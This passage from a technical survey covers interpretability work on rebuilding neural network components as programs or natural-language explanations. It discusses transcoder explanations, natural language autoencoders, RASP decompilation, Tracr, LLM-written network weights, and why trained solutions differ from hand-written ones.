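Hayes and colleagues replaced only the attention pattern, which sets how much a head attends to each word. They kept the learned matrices that determine what the head takes from those words and adds to the activations for later layers. Matching the pattern therefore doesn't explain the head's effect. For example, two heads can attend to the same word, but one makes it more likely to come next while the other makes it less likely, as the head that suppresses "love" does.

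McDougall and colleagues tested that head's attention and output separately. For attention, they kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier words that the model was predicting most strongly, and used averages for the rest. For output, they kept only the part that lowers the score of the attended word. They then compared the resulting change in the model's predicted probabilities with the change caused by mean ablation.

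| What they kept | Share of the head's effect preserved |
|---|---|
| Only attention to strongly predicted words | 95.2% |
| Only the lowering of the attended word's score | 81.1% |
| Both restrictions together | 76.9% |

The rule for what the head writes lost nearly four times as much as the rule for where it attends, and even a perfect overlap score would not have shown this. McDougall's team filtered the head's learned output rather than writing a new head, so the strength of the attention and of the suppression still came from the trained weights. A complete replacement would have to calculate when and how strongly the head acts, which the team says its account doesn't predict exactly.

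The same head would pose another difficulty for Hayes's method, whose Python programs receive only the sentence. The head attends to "love" because earlier layers predict "love", so a program imitating it would have to work out that prediction from the sentence alone. Programs written for a whole network can avoid this problem by passing intermediate results from one step to the next.

### A feedforward layer in English

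Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, attempted a more ambitious substitution in a small language model, Pythia 160M. They worked on one of its feedforward layers, which process each position in the text separately. Single units in such layers often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers first trained a transcoder, a wider layer that learns to produce the same output from the same input with only a few of its units active at a time. Their transcoder had 32,768 units, called latents, of which 32 were active on each token (a word or piece of a word).

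A transcoder has an encoder, which determines how active each latent is, and a decoder, which multiplies each activation by a learned vector and adds up the results. Paulo and Belrose replaced the encoder with ratings based on written explanations. A language model wrote a one-sentence explanation of each latent from texts that activated it. Llama 3 8B then received the explanation and a new passage, and rated on a ten-point scale how strongly the latent should respond to the last token. They rescaled the ratings, kept the 32 highest, and ran them through the decoder and the rest of Pythia. Testing 10,000 passages took about 327 million ratings.

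They compared the resulting losses with those of Pythia at earlier points in its training:

| Change to the layer | Share of training data giving a similar loss |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with its learned encoder | 25% |
| All latents predicted from explanations | 10–15% |
| Layer's output set to zero | About the same as the row above |
| Predictions without the adjustment of scale | Almost none |

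The explanations recovered almost nothing relative to the zero baseline. When the researchers replaced only some of the latents, replacing those with the best explanations did about as well as zeroing them, and replacing a random selection did worse. A sparse autoencoder at the same layer gave similar results. The transcoder itself had already lost a good deal of the layer's function before the researchers used any English explanations, as the first row shows.

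### False positives and imprecise magnitudes

An explanation can be true of every text that activates a latent and still be too broad. Suppose a latent responds to "his" only before a word for a family member, as in "his brother", and the explanation is "male pronouns". Llama would predict activity on every real case, but also on most other uses of "he", "him" and "his".

Because so few latents are active, even a small error rate produces many false positives. With 32 latents active and 32,736 inactive, a predictor that correctly classifies 99% of the inactive ones still turns on 327 by mistake, about ten times the number that should be active. Llama correctly classified only 80%, which means more than 6,500 false positives per token. The usual way of grading explanations hides this problem. Paulo and Belrose calculated their scores from 100 texts that activated a latent and 100 that did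 not, but in real use inactive cases outnumber active ones by about a thousand to one.

Their scale adjustment, called quantile normalization, was meant to help. It keeps the order of Llama's ratings for each latent but changes the values to match the distribution of the real activations. An average latent is active on about one token in a thousand, so only about ten of 10,000 ratings stay above zero. This removes most of the false positives, but it also removes many correct predictions if Llama gave hundreds of passages the same high rating.

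Unlike c and d, this adjustment gives each latent its real frequency and range of values, which were not in the explanation. The adjustment is also hard to estimate from so few active cases. When Paulo and Belrose took the distribution from the real activations on the test passages, the rewritten layer did better than zeroing. They expect that a larger sample would give the same improvement without using the test passages, but they didn't have the resources to check. Their negative result therefore depends partly on the calibration, and their positive result depends on information that a rebuild would not have.

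A companion study from EleutherAI measured errors on active and inactive latents separately. It used a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B with about 131,000 latents, of which about 50 are active at a time. Llama 3.1 8B correctly identified around 40% of the active latents and about 90% of the inactive ones. That still left 13,000 false positives, or about 650 for every correct detection. The researchers estimate that the model would have to correctly identify at least 99.9% of the inactive latents.

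Even when Llama only had to rate latents known to be active, its ratings correlated with the real values at just 0.1 to 0.2. A latent with an activation of 8 might get a prediction of 2, and the decoder would then add a vector a quarter of the right length. Strong activations were easier to detect than weak ones, and they also matter most. Keeping the most active latents restored Gemma's predictions much faster than keeping a random selection. With only the top 20% in place, the distance from the original predictions was of the same order of magnitude as with all of them, but the researchers thought Gemma's performance would probably still suffer significantly.

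More detailed explanations would therefore have to specify when a latent stays inactive, especially in texts similar to those that activate it. Paulo and Belrose suggest writing explanations from pairs of very similar latents, so that each explanation has to state how the two differ. Explanations would also have to include what makes an activation strong or weak. "Male pronouns", for example, would become something like "'his' before a family member, strongest for brothers, inactive before possessions". Nobody knows how long such descriptions would have to be for the layer to work.

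### Text that a trained model turns back into activations

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used much more detailed text. They trained one language model to describe an activation vector in a few paragraphs and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations of three Claude models. Researchers can put the reconstructed vector into the original network in the same way, but this is not strictly a rebuild, because training produced both the description and the model that converts it back into a vector.

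Fraser-Taliente's team took a rhyming couplet that a model would normally end with "rabbit" and changed the description of the model's activation to be about a mouse. They then reconstructed the activation from the edited description and put it in place of the real one. Claude Haiku 3.5 consistently ended the couplet with "mouse", but Claude Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. Adding only the difference between the edited and unedited reconstructions worked on Opus about half the time.

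The drawback is that a trained interpreter can learn to use false descriptions. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers started training one autoencoder with deliberately false descriptions. After training, it captured 68% of the variation, compared with 70% for a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. Llama had no such training in Paulo and Belrose's experiment, so the sentences could only work through their ordinary meaning. That made the test harder to pass, but a pass would have been better evidence that the sentences were right.

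False statements are also common in the descriptions that normally trained autoencoders produce. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four autoencoders that Anthropic had released and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of their assertions. When they trained their own, this share rose as the reconstructions improved. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made false statements less common by briefly rewarding true ones at the end of training. They also found that after the first hundred rounds of training, the descriptions became less informative about how a model had solved a maths problem, even as the reconstructions kept improving.

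## Programs extracted from transformers and compiled back into weights

A program for a whole network can pass results from one line to the next, unlike the Python programs for single attention heads. Researchers have extracted such programs from small trained networks and written a compiler that turns programs into weights.

### Python code from recurrent networks

An early automated method, MIPS, worked on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a hidden state (a short list of numbers) from each step to the next. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, describe four steps:

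1. Train networks of different sizes and look for the smallest that gets every test answer right.
2. Simplify its weights with changes that leave its answers the same.
3. Find the whole numbers or bits that the hidden states represent, and tabulate how they change at each step.
4. Search for the simplest formulas that reproduce the tables, and insert them into a Python loop.

As an example of the third step, a hidden unit might take the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. Each value is 1.5k + 0.2 for k = 1, 2, 4 or 5, so the program can store the integer k instead. In a network that added binary numbers, 10,000 hidden states fell into four clusters, which represented two bits: the current digit of the answer and the carry. The extracted code was ordinary column addition.

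The second step, simplification, makes the code much more readable. For a network that adds up the last five numbers in a list, the code extracted without simplification had five variables with starting values such as 198 and 483, and updates such as "next e = a + b − e − 187". With simplification, the five variables held the last five numbers. Both programs gave the right sums.

MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks that a recurrent network had learned perfectly. It succeeded on addition modulo 3 but failed on every modulus from 4 to 8. Michaud and colleagues found two main causes of failure. In some networks, noise put a few wrong integers into the tables, so no simple formula fitted them. Others, such as those that found the most frequent number, stored continuous quantities and had no discrete states to extract. Zhang, Bi and colleagues later designed a transformer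 with discrete internal steps to make extraction easier (*Weights to Code*, 2026). Their method did about as well as MIPS on the tasks both were tested on and also handled some continuous calculations.

### RASP, a language for transformers

MIPS relies on finite-state machines as the natural counterpart of recurrent networks. Transformers, which process all positions at once, had no such counterpart until *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) proposed a small programming language called RASP. Every RASP variable is either a sequence with one entry per position or a table showing which positions attend to which. An elementwise operation calculates each new entry from the entries at the same position, as a feedforward layer does. Two other operations together do what an attention head does. "Select" compares pairs of positions and marks the ones to attend to, and "aggregate"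 averages the values at the marked positions.

The following program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

| Line | Result for the input x, a, c, x |
|---|---|
| is_x = (tokens == "x") | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| prevs = select(indices, indices, <=) | Each position marks itself and all earlier ones |
| frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x) | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

The first line operates elementwise, the second compares position numbers ("indices"), and the third averages. At the third position, the marked tokens are x, a and c, one of which is an x.

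A RASP program also predicts how many layers and heads a transformer needs for the task. Weiss and colleagues wrote programs for eight tasks and trained transformers of the predicted sizes. On seven of the tasks, the best transformer got more than 99.5% of test answers right. But the learned attention fully matched the program on only one task, counting how often each token occurs in an input with a start marker. For reversing a list, the second layer matched, but the first seemed to compute the list's length differently.

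The mismatch was clearer for sorting. The written program needs two layers, but transformers with one layer reached 99.0% accuracy, compared with 99.8% for two. The one-layer transformers appeared to count each token and write the tokens out in order, which works when there are few possible tokens. On three of the harder tasks, including sorting, Weiss and colleagues also trained transformers with a penalty for attention that differed from the program's. These transformers learned attention patterns similar to the program's and still got more than 99% right. A transformer can therefore run the written sorting program, although those trained without the penalty seem to have learned another method.

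### Decompiling a trained transformer

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, derive the program from the weights instead of writing it first. They first rewrite the entire network in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP in which "select" gives graded scores that pass through softmax, as in a real attention head.

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so the final vector is a sum of contributions that took different paths through the layers. D-RASP gives each path its own variable, starting with one for the token and one for its position. The attention score of a first-layer head therefore splits into four parts, which compare token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each part is a table with tokens or positions as its rows and columns, which makes it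 easier to read than the original matrices.

This translation is exact as long as a fixed scaling can replace layer normalization, which rescales each vector according to its own spread. The translation is also far too long to read, because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. For finding the most frequent token in a string, a one-layer transformer with four heads became 56 lines, and a four-layer one became 16,201,616 lines.

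Next, the researchers prune by intervention, attaching a trainable gate to each connection. A shut gate replaces whatever passed through the connection with a constant, using Li and Janson's optimal ablation. They train the gates to shut as many as possible while keeping the outputs close to the original network's. To avoid writing out millions of lines, they prune whole heads and layers first, then individual paths. Finally, they try to replace each remaining table or function with a standard one from a library, such as "attend to the same token" or "attend to the previous position".

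A program was considered successful if it matched the network on at least 90% of inputs, where a match means the same prediction at every position that counted in training. Both programs for finding the most frequent token shrank to three lines. These average all the tokens, use the averages as scores for the possible answers, and convert the scores to probabilities.

### A recovered sorting program

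The sorting task gives the transformer a list such as 10, 15, 4, 9 and a separator, and the transformer writes the sorted list one number at a time. The recovered program does the following at each step:

1. Score every number in the list against the latest number written. The score is highest for numbers slightly larger than it, then falls off.
2. Average the tokens using these scores. After 9, most of the weight goes to 10, with less on 15.
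3. Keep only the token with the most weight.
4. Output that token.

At the separator, the smallest number scores highest, so the output starts with 4. After 15, no larger number is left and attention spreads over the list. The third step turns the resulting average into the marker that ends the answer.

This differs from the sorting program by Weiss and colleagues, which places each token by counting the smaller ones. The tasks also differ slightly, because their transformers output all the positions at once.

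The sorting program's table of scores still comes from the trained weights, and its third step is a learned function that the researchers interpreted by trying sample inputs. Across the published programs, library versions replaced only 34% of the attention tables, 30% of the output tables and 19% of the feedforward functions. Most of these programs are therefore only partial rebuilds, and much of their content is the original network with pieces removed, rewritten in a form that a person can read.

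### Programs and longer inputs

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks, a transformer still worked on the longer inputs, and all eight yielded a program. The researchers got neither a transformer that generalized nor a program for binary addition, copying strings with repeated symbols, or deciding whether the number of ones is even. They also used 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Fourteen of the 17 transformers generalized to longer strings, and nine of those 14 yielded a program. The three that did not generalize yielded none.

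*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) had already linked short RASP programs to success on longer inputs. A RASP program uses the same lines at every input length, so a transformer that runs a short one has a method that doesn't depend on length. A transformer could instead learn a separate rule for each position, such as copying the fifth token to the twelfth place, but those rules would take many lines to write and might not work on longer inputs.

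More recent research supports and refines this link. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports that transformers generalized reliably to longer inputs on languages with a program in C-RASP, a counting-based dialect, and failed on languages without one. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) addresses experiments that seemed to contradict this. For some kinds of C-RASP program, the required training sample can grow exponentially with the size of the smallest program, so a suitable program may exist but be impractical to learn.

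Part of the pattern in the decompiling results comes from the test. Huang and colleagues compared programs with transformers on inputs of up to 150 tokens, so a program for a transformer that failed on long inputs had to reproduce its wrong answers. They then retested six transformers that were nearly perfect on short inputs, using only inputs of those lengths. Three yielded programs and three still did not.

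Failing to find a program doesn't prove that none exists. For strings of nested brackets, the transformers for maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12 yielded similar programs that compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets. The transformer for depth 3 got every test right but stopped working when the researchers held its layer normalization fixed, so the method could not translate it.

The researchers also trained ten transformers on each of the eight successful tasks, changing only the random seed:

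| Task | Decompiled | Worked on longer inputs | Different pruned networks | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent token | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Three interleaved bit strings | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 7 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
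| Copying in reverse | 9 | 8 | 5 | 4 |

Here, yielding a program was strongly linked to generalizing to longer inputs, but at least three transformers yielded programs without generalizing, and at least three others generalized without yielding one.

### Tracr and the look of compiled weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Tracr first works out which values each variable can take. It then turns each elementwise operation into a feedforward block and each select-aggregate pair into an attention head, using a library of handmade parts. Finally, it assigns the parts to layers and fills in the weight matrices.

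The program for the fraction of x's becomes a transformer with 14 numbers at each position. Twelve hold the input, one holds is_x and one holds frac_prevs. The first feedforward layer writes is_x, and the second attention layer writes frac_prevs. The other two layers do nothing and are there only because the architecture alternates between the two kinds. The second attention layer gives marked positions a score of 100 and most others a score of 0. After softmax, an unmarked position with a score of 0 has about e⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of a marked one.

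Compiled weights look very different from learned ones. Tracr reserves separate directions for each variable in every layer, even those that don't use it. Each component reads and writes only a few of these directions, so most of the weights are zero. Trained networks often store features in superposition instead, where their directions overlap. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that compiled transformers often have more layers than they need.

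Lindner and colleagues tried to compress the compiled networks' activations by training a single matrix, with all other weights fixed. The example above then needed only six numbers per position instead of 14. A sorting program also stayed almost perfectly accurate after compression, but the average similarity between its layer outputs and the compiled ones was only about 0.8, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction. The compiled network stored each token's destination as a list with a single 1, whereas the compressed network seemed to store it as one number, even though training had penalized differences in the layer outputs. So although the two networks' outputs matched, the original program no longer described exactly what the compressed network did.

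### Training a network to hold a known algorithm

In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to run known algorithms with more natural weights. Of the 86 transformers, 85 are based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified account of how GPT-2 completes sentences with the right name.

Gupta and colleagues first assign each working part of the compiled network to a part of the new one. During training, they run both networks on one input but swap in a part's activation from another input. For example, they could run the program that computes the fraction of x's so far on "x a c x" but take is_x from "x x a a". The compiled network would then output 1, 1, 2/3, 1/2, and the new network has to output the same values. Swapping the activation of an unassigned part of the new network must leave its output unchanged. They found that without this second requirement,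 unassigned parts also influenced the output, so the intended algorithm did not fully explain the network's behavior.

In the example the researchers show, the weights are distributed much more like those of an ordinarily trained transformer than like Tracr's. When the researchers replaced activations with their averages, only the parts assigned to the algorithm affected the answers, but setting activations to zero (zero ablation) showed effects from other parts too. They suggest that the algorithms may not describe the networks entirely accurately, though they also consider zero ablation unreliable.

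These transformers are mainly useful for testing interpretability tools, since researchers know which parts a tool should find. Two tools had seemed about equally good on circuits that people had worked out by hand, but one was clearly better on this collection. The networks are very small and each runs only one algorithm, so a tool that works on them could still fail on a language model. The transformers also show that natural-looking weights can implement a handwritten algorithm, but they don't show that ordinary training would find it.

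### What a match between code and network tests

When the rebuild is code, a match tests the algorithm but gives little evidence of how the weights carry it out. The ten transformers for the most frequent token had seven different structures after pruning, yet all of them gave the same program. RASP also allows any function in an elementwise line, so one line could multiply two cosines without specifying how a network of ReLU units forms the product. Compiling the program with Tracr wouldn't show how the trained network does this, because the compiler would supply its own handmade weights. Lindner and colleagues suggest compiling part of a program and putting it into a trained network. That would test whether the part does its job there, but not whether the learned weights do it the same way.

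Matching a transformer's outputs can be a weak test even of whether a program uses the same algorithm. One of the sorting transformers got at least 97.8% of answers right in every range of lengths. Python's built-in sort function would therefore agree with it at least that often, well above the 90% threshold, even though the transformer presumably doesn't run Python's algorithm.

The same problem affects the results from recurrent networks. Michaud and colleagues also gave GPT-4 Turbo a pair of example lists for each task and asked it to guess the rule and write the code. It solved 30 of the 62 tasks, 19 of which MIPS also solved. Each of those 19 tasks has two perfect programs, one derived from a network's weights and one guessed from its behaviour, and we can't tell from their scores which one describes the network. The evidence that the MIPS program does so comes from the extraction, which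 found the program's variables in the hidden states.

Deriving a program from weights is easiest when the weights came from a program. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), one language model wrote a network for the game Breakout, and another turned it back into Python that matched the network in every game state. When the weights are learned, the extracted program depends partly on the settings. Huang and colleagues pruned 21 transformers repeatedly with different penalties on length. Ten gave the same program every time, and for 17 of the 21, the pruned networks were always smaller or larger versions of the published one. The other four sometimes gave structures that did not fit inside one another, even though every program counted had passed the 90% threshold.

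A program derived from weights still has an advantage over a guess, because its lines correspond to particular paths through the network. If the sorting program is right, researchers should be able to use it to predict how changing the scores in the corresponding attention head will change which number comes next, which they couldn't do with Python's sort function.

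## Hand-written and trained solutions to the same task

Most of the rebuilds described so far began with a study of the trained network, but a person or a language model can also write weights directly from the rules of the task. Networks written this way can do the task well and still differ from trained ones in almost every weight, so their success is weak evidence about what training produces. Researchers showed this in November 2026 with networks written by language models. Earlier hand-coded networks help explain why training leads to different solutions.

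### A Breakout network written in one reply

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the rules and source code of three simple video games and asked for the weights of a network to play each one. Astra had to answer in a single reply, without running code or watching the network play. In Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, Astra's network averaged 517 points. A network of the same size scored 25 after 500 million steps of training with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard method that adjusts weights according to the rewards earned in play.

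Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the experiment within days. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* reports that Astra's new Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307. To check whether Astra was recalling a network from its training data, the researchers invented two versions of the game, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. Networks that Astra wrote for these versions averaged 515, while a network written for the ordinary game scored 0.5 and 0.0 on them.

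The researchers also asked Astra for the same strategies as Python programs:

| Game | Astra's program | Astra's networks (average) | PPO, 100 million steps | PPO, 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 696 | 457 | 15.8 | 25.3 |
| Seaquest | No result | 25.5 | 5.6 | 88.9 |
| Asterix | 127 | 66.2 | 25.8 | 55.2 |

These scores are poor evidence that writing weights works better than training them. The PPO scores come from Takehi's team, who probably did not tune the method well. Other researchers have reported about 679 points on Breakout with a fine-tuned version of PPO, although their setup may have differed.

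The weights themselves are more informative. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, also wrote a Breakout network that played fairly well, and the Turing team compared both written networks with a trained one:

| | Written by Astra | Written by Opus 5.5 | Trained with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weights that are not zero | 4% (815 of 20,486) | 6% | Nearly all |
| Median size of those weights | 10 | 30 | 0.08 |
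| Largest weight | 1,000 | 108 | Below 9 |

The first row partly reflects the weights' initial values. Training begins with small random weights, and if an input is never active, the weights leading out of it never change. Many of the trained network's non-zero weights may therefore do nothing. It is harder to explain the sizes this way, or why Astra's network uses only six of the 32 units in its first layer.

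Those six units calculate where the ball will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. The network uses no information about the bricks. This rule scores about 500 points, but a trained network might play equally well using a different method.

### Reading the program back

The Turing team then asked Opus 5.5 and a separate session of Astra to translate the written Breakout network into Python. The team let both models analyse the weights with code but told them not to run the network or simulate the game. They finished in about six and four minutes, respectively. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested, and both averaged 502.9 points over 1,000 games, as the network did. The two models also gave the same account of the units, which matched the notes Astra made when it wrote the network. Two units track the direction of the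 ball, and four predict its landing column after any bounces off the walls.

Such an exact translation is possible because the large weights make units behave like switches. Suppose a unit receives 500 × (landing column − paddle column) and its output levels off at −1 and 1. Columns are whole numbers, so the output can only be −1, 0 or 1, which mean move left, stay or move right, and three lines of code describe the unit completely. If the weight were 0.08 instead, the unit's output on a board ten columns wide could take 19 different values between about −0.6 and 0.6. Later layers might use any of the differences between these values, and a short rule would have to ignore most of them.

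The size of the hand-written weights also affected which boards the translations covered. The decision units in Astra's network have weights of 200 to 1,000, and its translations hold even for boards that could never occur in a game. The decision units in Opus 5.5's network have weights of ±3, and exact rules describe that network only on boards that can occur in a game. Networks that played poorly were just as easy to translate. Earlier models had written Breakout networks that scored 14 and 1, and the programs derived from them matched every move, including the mistakes.

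Trained networks have been harder to read than hand-written ones. The Turing team trained a network of about 17,000 weights to play Whac-A-Mole and showed Astra the weights. Astra found all nine holes and named the game in each of three runs. But it incorrectly described the player as catching a mole by stepping on it, and it misidentified the action that whacks the mole as one to avoid.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar pattern when he gave Opus 5.5 the weights of trained image classifiers. In one network, he had changed the order of the output labels. Opus correctly grouped outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, but it named them according to the dataset's usual order, so every name was wrong. These tests were harder than the Breakout translations because the models had no tools for analysing the weights, but the results still support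 Maier's (2026) objection in *Weight-Space Programming* that turning a hand-designed algorithm into weights is no evidence of understanding trained weights.

Written networks could still serve as test cases for interpretability tools, as Tracr's compiled transformers do.

### Tasks without a short program

A translation can only return the program that went into the weights, and some tasks have no good short program. The Turing team chose classifying handwritten digits as an example of such a task. They asked Astra for a classifier with the same two hidden layers as the game networks, again in one reply and without seeing any images.

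Astra's three networks got 55.7%, 47.2% and 46.0% of the test images right, an average of 49.6%. A trained network of the same shape got 96.7%. A much simpler method, which compares each image with the average image of each digit, got 82.0%. The first layers of Astra's networks detected strokes, the insides of loops and ink in certain regions, and the second layers matched these features against several hand-drawn versions of each digit. Astra's networks recognised 74% to 86% of the 0s and 1s but only 17% to 23% of the 9s.

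The result for average images suggests that Astra lacked data from real handwriting and had only general knowledge of what digits look like. The average-image rule is even simpler than Astra's, but it uses 7,840 numbers (784 pixels for each of ten digits) calculated from real handwriting. A faithful rebuild of the trained classifier might likewise need thousands of numbers that no rule supplies. The researcher would have to copy them from the trained weights or estimate them from the same images, which would weaken the test.

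Language models asked to write weights for such tasks tend to reuse features that people have already invented. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) had Claude Fable 5.2 set all 5,994 weights of a digit classifier. The model could draw filters and templates but not fit them to data, and after each attempt it saw only the loss, the accuracy and which digits the classifier had confused. The result resembled hand-crafted image recognition from before deep learning.

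Toumbourou saw much the same in a network of about 1.5 million weights that Astra had written to play Go on a small board. The network detects concepts that Go players already have names for, such as liberties (the empty points next to a group of stones) and eyes. Before Astra had tested it, the network won 26% to 43% of its games against a trained network of the same size. After Astra had revised the weights using 50 batches of test runs, it won 70% to 79%. Known concepts can therefore be enough to win, at least against this opponent, but the trained network may not use them.

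### Different edits with a similar effect

Language models have also edited trained weights, and different edits can produce a similar improvement there too. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, often gets stuck repeating the same few lines of reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, 93% of its answers reached the length limit. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to improve the model's maths without training it. Astra found a direction in the activations linked to this repetition and subtracted it from 131,072 weights in two layers, which is 0.016% of the model. The share of correct answers rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

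In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5. Kundu allowed Claude 10, 25 or 50 test runs on practice problems, and its edits raised the model's score from 6.7% to 51.4%, 55.2% and 58.1% respectively. All the edits acted on the output, and none changed the loop direction. They changed the output scores of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the model's reasoning, and reduced the differences between all the output scores.

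The last change has the same effect as raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses words. Suppose that at each step the word that continues a loop has a logit 3 higher than the only alternative. The model then picks it 95% of the time, and the chance of staying in the loop for 20 steps is about 38%. If an edit halves every logit, the gap shrinks to 1.5, the model picks the word 82% of the time, and the chance of staying in the loop for 20 steps drops to about 2%.

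Kundu tested how much of the gain came from this effect by making only the temperature change. This produced about a third of the full gain on MATH-500, raising the score to between 20.9% and 22.1%. On a test of following instructions, it produced nearly all of the improvement. The whole gain therefore can't be credited to a precise repair of the model's reasoning.

Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, found a third set of changes. He kept Astra's idea of pushing against the loop direction but chose the weights with linear programming, a standard method for finding the best values under linear constraints. His version did the same job by changing an eighth as many weights.

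All three edits stop the model from looping. A loop can be interrupted in many places, so the higher score doesn't show where the loops begin. It also doesn't show that the edits taught the model any maths. Neither Astra nor Claude could improve Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops.

### Correct actions and low loss

Training can produce a different solution from the one a person would write. Rohin Shah gave an example in a comment on *Teaser*, a post about setting transformer weights by hand. He had once written the weights of a network for a gridworld, a simple game in which an agent moves between the squares of a grid. His network always chose the best action, but gradient descent later learned a very different algorithm.

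Shah's network gave each action a score, comparable to a Q-value, which estimates the total future reward if the agent takes that action. He only needed the best action to score highest, so he often left the scores very close together. The trained network spread them further apart, which did not change the best policy but lowered the loss.

Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the better action's score moves further ahead of the other's. If two actions have scores of 1.01 and 1.00, the network gives the better one a probability of 50.2%, and the loss is 0.69. If the scores are 6 and 1, the probability is 99.3% and the loss is 0.007. A player who always takes the action with the higher score behaves the same way in both cases. But gradient descent would keep changing the first network's weights long after its choices were right, and might reorganise the earlier layers to produce larger gaps.

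Shah called this only part of the reason, and he gave no measurements. He advised examining the trained network before assuming that it works like the handwritten one.

### An exact counter that training moves away from

In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) measured the same kind of pull on a counting task. Each string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb. A network reads one symbol at a time and predicts the next, so after the first b it has to keep track of how many b's are left.

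They used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that updates each of its memory values as follows:

new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × candidate

The gates lie between 0 and 1, and the candidate lies between −1 and 1. Lan and colleagues wrote weights that hold both gates at 1 and make the candidate 1 for an a and −1 for a b. On aaabbb, the memory goes 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and ends at 0, as it should. The gates have to be extremely close to 1. If the forget gate were 0.99, the first a would count for only 0.48 after 73 more symbols. A gate gets close enough to 1 only when its input is large, which is why many of the hand-written weights and biases are 127 or 254.

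The researchers then trained LSTMs of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings and random seeds, on strings with at most 21 a's. The best trained network had learned a rough counter that gradually lost some of its count. It was right for up to 72 a's and failed at 73, where it began to predict the end of the string one symbol too early. Its accuracy on strings with up to 1,500 a's was 77.3%, compared with 100% for the hand-written network.

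To see whether better training might have found the exact counter, they compared the lowest training loss in the neighbourhood of each network under several objectives:

| Objective | Near the written network | Near the best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| With a penalty on the size of the weights (L1) | 250 | 16.7 |
| With a penalty on their squares (L2) | 37,200 | 42.3 |
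| Minimum description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

The two penalties are commonly used to discourage memorization, and both heavily penalize large weights. At the strength used in the table, a single weight of 127 adds 0.1 × 127², or about 1,613, to the L2 loss, which is 38 times the trained network's entire loss. Using 127 exaggerates the gap somewhat, because an input of about 20 is already enough to round a gate to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. But with its weights scaled down to match, the counter would still have a loss of about 1,000.

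Cross-entropy alone doesn't favour the exact counter either. The loss covers only the strings in the training set, so getting 73 a's right doesn't lower it. Some lengths will also be slightly more common in a random sample than they should be, and a network that copies the sample's frequencies gets a lower loss than one with the true probabilities. One trained network reached a loss of 0.357, just below the hand-written network's 0.358, with a test accuracy of only 65%.

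Minimum description length is the only objective in the table that ranks the hand-written network first. It adds the number of bits needed to write down the network to the number needed to encode the data using the network. A whole number such as 127 takes few bits, while 0.02234 takes many because it has to be stored as 1,117/50,000. Gradient descent can't minimise this objective directly because the number of bits changes in jumps.

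Lan and colleagues examined only small regions around each network, so they couldn't rule out a different exact counter with a low loss under the usual penalties. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test on other recurrent networks in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. They started training from an exact solution and checked whether training preserved it. On all three languages they could test with gradient descent, the networks got worse on test strings. For matched brackets, the test loss started 0.8% above the theoretical minimum. It rose only slightly without a penalty, to 1.0% above the minimum, but reached 5.0% with a strong L1 penalty and 4.4% with a strong L2 penalty.

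When the researchers instead used an evolutionary search to minimise description length, the simplest exact networks stayed almost unchanged. But the search cut a handwritten network for nested sums from 967 bits to 431, and one for a fragment of English from 870 to 414, with test losses within about 2% of the optimum. So even an objective that suits exact solutions would not have produced these two handwritten networks.

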